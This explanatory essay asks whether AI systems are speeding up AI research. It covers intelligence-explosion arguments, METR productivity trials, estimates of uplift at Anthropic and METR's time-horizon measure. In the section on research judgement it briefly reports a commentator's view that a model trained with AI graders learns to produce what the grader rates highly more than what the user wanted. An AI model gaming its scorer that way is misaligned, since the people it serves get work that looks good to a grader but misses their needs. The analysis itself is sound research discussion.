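# Why a capable language model might not accelerate AI research: recursive self-improvement and takeoff speed

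## The feedback loop and the three claims made about it

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now use their own language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce prose and computer code) for much of the work of making the next ones. Some researchers expect this loop to lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress gets faster and faster. Others expect a useful but limited gain, or a burst of faster progress that fades. Researchers also disagree about takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from one level of ability, such as automating coding, to a much higher one, with guesses ranging from months to decades.

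Writers use "recursive self-improvement" in conflicting ways. In a research note, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pointed out that some apply the term to any feedback from a model to its successors, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development without humans. Anthropic uses it in *When AI builds itself* to mean a system that can design and develop its own successor unaided, and adds, "We are not there yet." In the broadest of these senses, recursive self-improvement began some time ago.

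### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the argument, filled in the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any human at every intellectual activity.
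2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than humans can.
4. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, it can therefore design a machine better than itself, and the same goes for that machine and each one after it.

If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and expected the first of these machines before 2000.

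These steps show only that the series goes up, not how large each increase is or how long it takes. Chalmers added "soon after" to the premises and took it to mean "within decades", while noting that some people would say days. He also allowed for "defeaters", such as a war or a decision not to build the machines.

For an explosion, Good needs a further assumption about difficulty, the simplest being that each improvement is no harder to find than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject whom Chalmers quotes, made this assumption explicit for computers in 1996, when he wrote that their speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are computers, the first doubling takes two years. The next takes one, because the designers now work twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at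 which point speed would be infinite if physics allowed it.

If each doubling instead needs twice as much work as the one before, the designers are twice as fast but the job is twice as long, so every doubling takes two years. If the work triples each time, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 years, and progress slows down even though every machine is better than its maker. Good's four steps hold in all of these cases. An explosion is still possible if the work gets harder, but only if difficulty grows more slowly than the designers' ability.

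*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) objects to Good's "unquestionably" on these grounds, and adds that a shortage of another input could also stop the process. Historical evidence supports caution. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's case against the argument says the number of transistors on the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022. It also cites research in which exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. But hardware is one input among several, so these figures don't settle how hard it is to keep improving AI software.

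### How AI progress is made

AI research is messier than Good's picture of one machine designing another, and AI can take over some parts of it long before others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages. Researchers first come up with ideas, such as a change to the training method or a new kind of data, and decide which to pursue. They then design an experiment, which includes writing and debugging code and collecting datasets. Next they run it, sometimes across many machines that someone has to watch for failures. Finally, they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. The ideas that work go into a final training run, in which chips adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months.

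Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it made up about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Even if a model writes the code for a test in a minute, researchers still need chips to run it and see whether the idea works.

Models already do a good deal at each stage. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI multiplied their output by about four, but the company suspects the true figure is somewhat lower.

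Claude also runs experiments. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In April 2026 the best model achieved a speedup of about 52x, while a skilled human would need four to eight hours to achieve 4x. The same month, Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents had worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed roughly 23% in about a week. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

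Sceptics focus on that last caveat. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the gains are concentrated in tasks whose answers a program can check. Salvaggio cites a study in which agents took on research questions from papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. The agents could build the experimental setup, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses, recognising that an approach had failed, and starting again. This objection concerns how far AI's help extends. Hardly anyone in the debate now denies that AI helps with AI research, and the dispute is over how much it helps and whether the effect lasts.

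### Measuring progress with effective compute

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) distinguishes AI progress that comes from using more computing power from progress that comes from better software. Software progress means gains in ability from better algorithms, data and training methods. Effective compute combines the two in one number, training compute multiplied by software efficiency.

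Suppose a company trains this year's model with four times the computing power of last year's, and its researchers have found methods that need only a third of the compute to reach any given level of ability. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. Both numbers are realistic. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 4 to 5 times a year for training compute, and estimates from about 3 to 10 times a year for software efficiency.

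If software progress then becomes twice as fast, efficiency triples twice in the year, a ninefold gain, and effective compute grows 4 × 9 = 36 times. That is about 5.2 doublings a year, up from 3.6. If each doubling adds about the same amount of ability, which fits the data so far reasonably well, the pace of progress (how fast overall AI ability improves, as a multiple of an earlier rate) rises by a factor of 1.4. AI as a whole speeds up much less than software because the chips arrive no faster than before.

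Forethought is mainly concerned with a software-only intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms make progress faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Because nobody has to build a factory first, Forethought thinks it could produce dramatically more advanced systems within months.

### Time saved, faster progress and progress that feeds itself

The claim that AI is speeding up AI research can mean that AI saves researchers time on tasks, that it raises the overall pace of progress, or that this increase in pace sustains itself. People often conflate these claims, but evidence for one may not settle the next.

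In an imaginary laboratory, a researcher spends four days writing the code for an experiment and then waits six days while chips run it. An AI system cuts the coding to half a day. The researcher now codes eight times as fast, but the whole cycle only shrinks from ten days to six and a half, so they finish about one and a half times as many experiments. If the laboratory's chips were already busy round the clock, the finished code joins a queue and the number of experiments per month stays the same. The researcher still saves three and a half days of coding per experiment, but progress is no faster unless they use that time to choose better experiments.

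The same gap appears when we reason backwards from faster progress to labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the useful work of human researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks what it would take for AI to double the overall pace. Since training compute grows no faster, software progress must more than double its pace, perhaps speeding up 2.5 to 3 times. (In the example above it would be a little over 3.) Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share in it are uncertain. Software progress needs experiment compute as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the compute is fixed, four times the labour gives only twice the progress, so Cotra squares the numbers and gets a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times. Allowing for the easy ideas having already been found brings the estimate to about 10.

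Cotra calls this very uncertain, and the squaring depends on labour and compute mattering equally, for which there is little evidence. Still, the direction is hard to dispute. A tenfold uplift here means that each researcher does ten days of work each day, which is far more than having ten colleagues. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, draws a comparison with the wartime physicists at Los Alamos. If they had thought twice as fast, the atomic bomb would not have come in half the time, because the plants that made the uranium and plutonium would have run no faster.

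If the imaginary laboratory had all the chips it needed and its AI doubled the pace of progress, two years of improvements would arrive in one. The laboratory would also use up its easy ideas twice as fast, and the remaining ones would take more work. If AI's contribution to research grew by less than the difficulty of those ideas over the year, the pace would fall back. If the two grew equally, the pace would stay doubled. The pace would keep rising without extra staff or chips only if AI's contribution grew by more. Cunningham and colleagues call this last case self-sustaining acceleration. Their rough calculation suggests that the loop has so far been too weak to produce it, though it seems to be getting stronger.

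Even an acceleration of that kind may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs a model's calculations on a chip. If that code already achieves half of the chip's maximum performance, AI can at most double its speed. A laboratory whose AI was good mainly at such work would progress faster for a while, then stall until AI began to help with the rest.

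Linch moves from one claim to another by treating a doubling this year as a reason to expect "a future 4x speedup, then 8x". The doubling itself has reasonable support. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress at the company had become about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the finding. A doubling is strong evidence that the pace has risen, but much weaker evidence that it will double again. Linch sees no strong reason for the acceleration to stop, but the same essay mentions the steep diminishing returns of research, which are a reason to expect that it will.

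### Where the loop can weaken

A model that codes well is several links away from AI progress that accelerates by itself. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, the strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links. If a 1% better model adds half a percent to research output, and 1% more research output adds half a percent to the quality of the next model, the loop passes on only a quarter of a percent. A single weak link can therefore undo several strong ones. The candidates are these:

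- Coding is only part of research, so a huge saving there can be a modest saving overall.
- Models may choose problems badly or make mistakes that people have to catch, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than staff can read it.
- Researchers who produce ideas faster on the same stock of chips may simply wait longer for results.
- Some work has to happen in order, and a training run that lasts three months delays its successor however many AI researchers are available.
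- Good ideas may become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them.
- AI may improve at the narrow business of making algorithms more efficient without improving as much at anything else.
- Companies may run short of chips, electricity, data or money, and governments may restrict what they build.

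## From time saved on coding to faster research

Coding is where AI most obviously helps researchers, and it is the part of their work that has been measured most often, but the results vary widely. In METR's trials with experienced developers, the effect of AI has ranged from slowing them down to making them about 1.2 times as fast, while staff at Anthropic estimated their own gain at around four times. Some of the gap is because models improved a lot between these studies. Much of the rest is because the studies asked different questions. AI can change the time a task takes and the value of what someone gets done in a month by very different amounts.

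### Timing developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in early 2025 with 16 open-source developers. On average, they had five years' experience with their project, which had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed bug fixes and new features that they wanted to work on anyway, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the developers listed the tasks before the coin flip, they could not look more productive just by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

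The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, the tasks took 19% longer. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a saving of 39%, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

In screen recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most developers reported having to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was also larger on the tasks they knew best, perhaps because an expert can fix a familiar bug faster than they can explain it.

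The measured slowdown is now out of date. The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that better models or less familiar code might give a different result. Their finding about beliefs remains more relevant. Even after many hours with the tools, the developers thought they were working faster when they were working slower, so someone's own sense of being faster is weak evidence that they are.

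METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. This time, AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, equivalent to working about 1.2 times (1/0.82) and 1.04 times as fast. Both estimates are noisy, with confidence intervals running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

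METR thinks the true speedup was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes "material acceleration" from newer models but gives no better estimate.

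If AI greatly sped up the missing tasks, we might expect to see some of that speedup in the tasks that developers did submit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for this and found a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These modest speedups make a fourfold gain across all coding in late 2025 harder to believe, but they provide little evidence about the 20-hour jobs that nobody submitted.

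METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used another method, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI. A language model read summaries of 5,305 sessions in which seven METR staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. The model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful output without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time each person actually spent gave time-savings factors of 1.5 to 13.

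METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound. In a comparison on 34 samples, the model's time estimates were usually longer than people's, and the sessions leave out everything staff did without Claude Code. Staff also used it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight code changes from one person, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time. However, a trial that times one task after another could easily miss the gain from running several agents at once. The person with the largest saving typically had more than two agents working at once, while the others had between one and one and a half.

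### What people report about their own work

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average they reported a productivity gain of 50%, up from the 20% they remembered for a year earlier. In a survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, the median answer was 100%, or twice the output. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks, reported a March poll in which staff estimated that they were about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Some forecasters start from a lower reading of the company's surveys and get a rise from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months.

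Engineers elsewhere report smaller but still large gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. Three other questions asked about the value of their work, including how long they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. The median answers to those questions were between 1.4 and 2 times. The same group's median estimate of AI's effect was therefore at least 1.5 times as high for speed as for value.

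Even the value figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had answered ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know the 2025 trial well, gave lower answers than any other group, but they may have overcorrected for a common mistake rather than just corrected for it. The sample also isn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

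Honest answers can mislead in several ways. The first trial suggests that people misjudge how long a task would have taken them without AI. A task that feels easier may seem quicker, and people may forget the minutes they spent waiting for a model or cleaning up after it. Developers in that trial believed they were 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their fourfold gain would shrink to about 2.7-fold, although there is no particular reason to think the error stays the same.

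People may also base their answers on the work that AI does best. In April 2026 an engineer at Anthropic used Claude to make more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error, and estimated that a human would have needed four years. But no one would have spent four years on it. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in its March poll by asking staff about projects they would have worked on anyway, but it acknowledges that many may not have thought carefully about the wording.

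Anthropic found a similar pattern when it followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real, but they tended to be smaller than they first seemed or to be good execution of a human's plan. The company followed up only the positive claims, so some shrinkage was to be expected.

The surveys still have some value. Anthropic pointed out in 2025 that its staff said they avoid giving Claude work under the conditions behind METR's slowdown, such as a large codebase and a lot of unwritten knowledge. And without a real improvement, the reported gains would have risen only if the exaggeration had grown. If staff overstated their gain by half in both August 2025 and March 2026, the error cancels when we compare the two surveys.

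### Why a tenfold gain in coding shrinks

Even if the reports are accurate and AI makes coding ten times faster, the rest of the work limits the total gain, as in the imaginary laboratory.

The standard way to work out that limit is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward for computers with many processors. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, of which a share p goes on coding. AI makes the coding s times faster and changes nothing else. The coding now takes p/s, the rest still takes 1 − p, and the overall speedup is the old time divided by the new:

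speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a 100-hour project includes 40 hours of coding. If coding becomes ten times faster, those 40 hours shrink to 4 and the project takes 64 hours, so research is about 1.56 times as fast (100/64). If coding became instant, the project would still take 60 hours, which limits the speedup to about 1.67 times. Most of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold increase in coding speed, and doubling coding speed is enough to make research 1.25 times as fast.

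The most that faster coding can raise someone's productivity depends on the share of their time they spent coding. If their mix of work stays the same, faster coding alone can make them four times as productive only if coding took up at least three quarters of their time. This is a reason to doubt that the answers from Anthropic's staff measure the effect of coding tools on an unchanged job.

The result also depends on whether we measure that share before or after AI speeds up the coding. METR's transcript study gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude, at four times the usual speed, and four hours in meetings. METR puts the total speedup at 2.5 times, but Amdahl's law gives 1.6 if we enter a coding share of one half. That half is the share after AI. Without AI, coding would have taken 16 of 20 hours, or 80%, and with p = 0.8 the formula also gives 2.5. Cunningham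 (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, raises this question of which share to use, and it is not always clear which one studies of AI productivity have used.

Anthropic has already run into a bottleneck of this kind. Its engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a constraint, and staff come up with more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. But Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change, and in a retrospective test the company found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If AI speeds up review as well as coding, a larger share of the job gets faster, and the limit on the overall speedup rises.

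### When researchers change how they work

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed mix of work, but researchers change the mix when coding gets faster. They can test ten variants of an idea instead of arguing about which is best, or build a tool that finds faults in the data instead of reading through it by hand. By shifting towards methods that rely more on code, they can speed up their research more than the formula predicts.

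METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pieces of code, each of which takes an hour. Before AI the engineer produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a piece of code, and the engineer, still spending four hours on each activity, produces four documents and eight pieces of code. There are now three ways to measure the gain:

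- The old day's work, four of each, would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
- The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 50%.
- The gain in value lies between the two, and depends on how useful the extra code is.

If value is the square root of documents times code, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. The old-work measure leaves out the benefit of rearranging the day. The new-work measure overstates the gain because it includes code that the engineer would not have bothered to write when coding took longer. The measures differ more when the time saved is larger. If a piece of code used to take five hours and now takes one, METR calculates a gain of 67% for the old work, 124% for value and 200% for the new work.

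Amdahl's law gives the old-work measure, which is 1.56 for the researcher who spends 40% of their time coding and becomes ten times faster at it. For the other two measures, suppose the researcher still spends 40% of their time coding and so produces ten times as much code. Without AI, this new workload would have taken 0.6 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 times as long. If the value of research depends on code and everything else in proportion to their original shares of time, it rises by a factor of 10 to the power of 0.4, or about 2.5. The same tool therefore makes the researcher 1.56, 2.5 or 4.6 times as productive, depending on the measure, and researchers surveyed about how long today's work would have taken without AI will tend to give the largest number.

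*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the mathematics behind this ordering. Cunningham, Whitfill and METR call a job a "Cadillac task" if someone takes it on only because AI has made it quick, and if it is worth far less than the time it would have taken without AI. An interactive chart might take a week to make by hand, but making it with AI doesn't save a week if nobody would have made it otherwise. For the same reason, Epoch AI, a research group, treats its own estimates of the effort behind AI-written code as an upper limit on the time saved.

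The ordering depends on people choosing well between tasks. It also depends on AI speeding up everything within a category by the same factor, which it often doesn't. METR criticises Tamkin and McCrory's estimate that use of Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. The estimate takes a fivefold speedup on the requests people actually send to Claude and applies it to whole categories of work, such as writing memos. But people may send Claude the memos it is good at and write the others themselves. Coding is a broad category too. AI may speed up writing a plotting script 20-fold but barely help with a delicate change to training code.

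### What eight times more code implies

Self-reports are unreliable and trials are becoming impractical, so it would be useful to start from something a company can count, such as the code its engineers add per day. At Anthropic, this has risen eightfold. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to infer labour uplift from this rise, first assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

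Kwa uses a production function, a formula that economists use to relate inputs to output. The simplest one here, called Cobb-Douglas, is

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

where Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else a researcher does and β is the share of time that went on coding before AI. If code grows by a factor M and nothing else changes, output grows by M^β. Kwa sets β at one half, which is roughly the median guess of the people he asked. Eight times more code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

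The result is sensitive to β. It falls to 2.3 with the 40% share from the earlier example, and to under 1.9 with a 30% share. Kwa says a fuller analysis should vary the share.

Cobb-Douglas also assumes a particular relationship between code and other work. They might be complements, like left and right shoes, so that more code is of little use without more ideas to go with it. Or they might be substitutes, like butter and margarine, so that a researcher can replace thinking with brute-force testing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, expresses how easily one can replace the other. It is zero for perfect complements, one for Cobb-Douglas and higher for closer substitutes. If coding becomes g times faster per hour and researchers divide their time as well as possible, the general formula for labour uplift is

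U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 this becomes Amdahl's law, the extreme case in which researchers can't replace any other work with code.

We know how much more code Anthropic produces, but we don't know g. So for each value of σ, Kwa worked out how fast coding must have become to give eight times the output, and what the labour uplift would then be:

| Elasticity σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
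|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The last column barely changes. If code and other work are complements, researchers shift time away from coding. Producing eight times as much code in so little time requires a very large speedup from AI, which frees many hours for their other work. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend most of their day coding, and a smaller speedup per hour is enough. The two effects nearly cancel, but only because the eightfold increase happens to be close to 7.4, the square of e. The answer would vary more if the increase were threefold or 30-fold.

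Kwa uses the same table to argue against strong complementarity between coding and the rest of the job. Under Amdahl's law, if researchers spend half their time coding, their code output could at most double, because their other work could at most double, so an eightfold increase would be impossible. Even at σ = 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would now be spending less than 4% of their time on code, which Kwa finds implausible. This is a good argument against applying Amdahl's law mechanically as long as the extra code is useful, since researchers could also exceed the limit by producing a lot of useless code.

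Kwa next divided code into low-stakes and high-stakes kinds, and assumed that AI speeds up high-stakes code much less. For instance, if low-stakes code used to take 70% of coding time, the eightfold total would require a speedup of about 14 times on that code and 2.4 times on the rest. Labour uplift would then be 2.4, and it ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the shares that Kwa considers plausible.

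The true figure might still be below two for three reasons. The first is that AI may write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 gives 4.4, and Kwa's last model then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more of the increase than this, because output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level while AI was already writing most of the code.

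Researchers may also write code they barely need. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics just to check one result. If someone can write such code 25 times faster and still thinks it worth the time, it should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as ordinary code, but that is a very low minimum. People may also write code because it has become fun, and so spend more time on it than is good for their research.

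On the other hand, Kwa's basic estimate of 2.8 assumes that AI does nothing for the rest of the job. If AI made that work just 1.3 times as productive, the estimate would rise to 3.2. Overall, Kwa thinks that coding agents probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than two, with 2.5 as a reasonable central guess. This estimate covers only labour. Progress also depends on computing power, so Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not doubled its pace of progress could still be true.

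Nate Rush, who helped run the 2025 trial, thinks Kwa infers too much from the line count alone. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, there is only about 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's basic formula would then give an uplift of √2.5, or about 1.6. Both think an uplift of two is plausible, but they disagree about how strongly the line count supports it.

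### How much the extra code is worth

There is a similar dispute about the share of code that AI writes. The figure for Anthropic's main codebase is more than 80%, and the company's leaders have given figures of 90% or more that include scripts and experimental code. People who write only a tenth of the code are not necessarily ten times as productive. If a team writes 100 lines a day by hand and then has AI add 900 lines of charts that nobody looks at, AI writes 90% of the code, but the team gets no more done than before.

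Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that AI writing 90% of code would probably make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people "cheaply generate lots of very low value code". One reader objected that this can't be right if we count only code that developers add to a shared codebase. For the gain to be that small, the reader argued, the average quality of that code would have to have collapsed, which is unlikely because good companies hold developers responsible for what they add. The reader would expect at least a fourfold gain.

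The reader has a point about quality. Anthropic says that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. But well-written code can still be unimportant. In the August 2025 survey, staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, and their examples include convenient dashboards as well as useful testing and documentation. Even if all of that work were worthless, excluding it would only reduce an eightfold increase to a little under sixfold. For low-value work to bring the uplift below two, it would have to make up a much larger share of the code in 2026 than it did of Claude-assisted work in 2025. That is possible, since people will write more code on a whim as it becomes easier to produce, but Anthropic has not published the data that would show it.

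In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt applies the same caution to the staff survey. On one straightforward reading, the 4x claim means that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour, in meetings and while thinking as well as when coding. Greenblatt considers this very unlikely. His low-confidence guess for Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a productivity multiplier of about 1.55 for all technical work and 1.75 for research engineering. He also thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

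The case rests partly on missing details. When Greenblatt wrote, Anthropic had not published the question or said how long people had spent answering it. Respondents might have imagined working four times as fast, or having four times as many colleagues, which is worth much less because colleagues have to coordinate. Or they might have estimated how long last week's tasks would have taken without AI, which is the new-work measure again. Anthropic later gave more details of the method.

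Greenblatt estimated that a true fourfold uplift would make overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, and said it would lead him to expect fully automated coding years earlier. Anthropic thought that doubling the rate of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Greenblatt thought a total uplift of about fivefold would be enough, so the two disagree about the effect of an uplift as well as its size.

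His 1.55 is lower than Kwa's 2.5 partly because Kwa's figure covers the whole second quarter of 2026, when staff had had more time with the new model, but mostly because they disagree about how much the extra code is worth. With Rush's assumptions, Kwa's formula gives 1.6, almost exactly Greenblatt's starting figure.

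## Research judgement, reliability and tasks without clear answers

Good code speeds up research only if someone has picked a question worth answering and can tell what the results mean. Models do both less reliably than they code, and their benchmark scores don't always show the difference. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

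Performance is uneven even within research engineering. OpenAI reports that its own agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model once it is trained).

Part of the explanation is how companies train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or person scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the problem is to write code that passes a set of tests, a computer can score thousands of attempts in an hour. Finding out whether a research direction was a good choice may take a year, and nobody learns how the alternatives would have turned out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows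 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also contrasts coding and mathematics with choosing a direction.

When there is no automatic test, a company can use another model as the scorer, but this may train the model to get high scores rather than do good work. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one person's impression of one model, but it is what we would expect from this kind of training.

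### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of progress on long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours.

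METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable times. An agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which we can write as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the agent's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is ten hours and k is 0.86, the agent has an 80% chance on a two-hour task and a 23% chance on a 40-hour one. Its 80% horizon is therefore two hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

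*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that the longest time horizon in METR's original data doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

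METR needed harder tasks because the best models could already do nearly all of the old ones. In January 2026, its suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 soon afterwards, it estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a guess made that January that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low. The November figure is close to the January guess, although it comes from different tasks.

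The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon rises by the same factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grew with task length would change the doubling time. For instance, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, their times would make those tasks look too short, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

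### Why the tasks are cleaner than real work

METR acknowledges the main objection to its measure, which is that its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The people it times are also new to the task, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or freelancer, not by someone who knows the project. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result rather than score it with a test.

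Code review gives an idea of how large the difference can be. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real bug fixes and other changes from open-source projects, scored by running tests. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain these projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass. At that rate, a model that passed the tests on 80% of tasks would produce acceptable changes for only about 40%.

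This may get worse as horizons grow. One commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* noted that METR had already spent several researcher-years timing people on its tasks, and that most work taking 16 hours or more isn't fully self-contained. A self-contained 100-hour task may therefore be something few people ever do at work.

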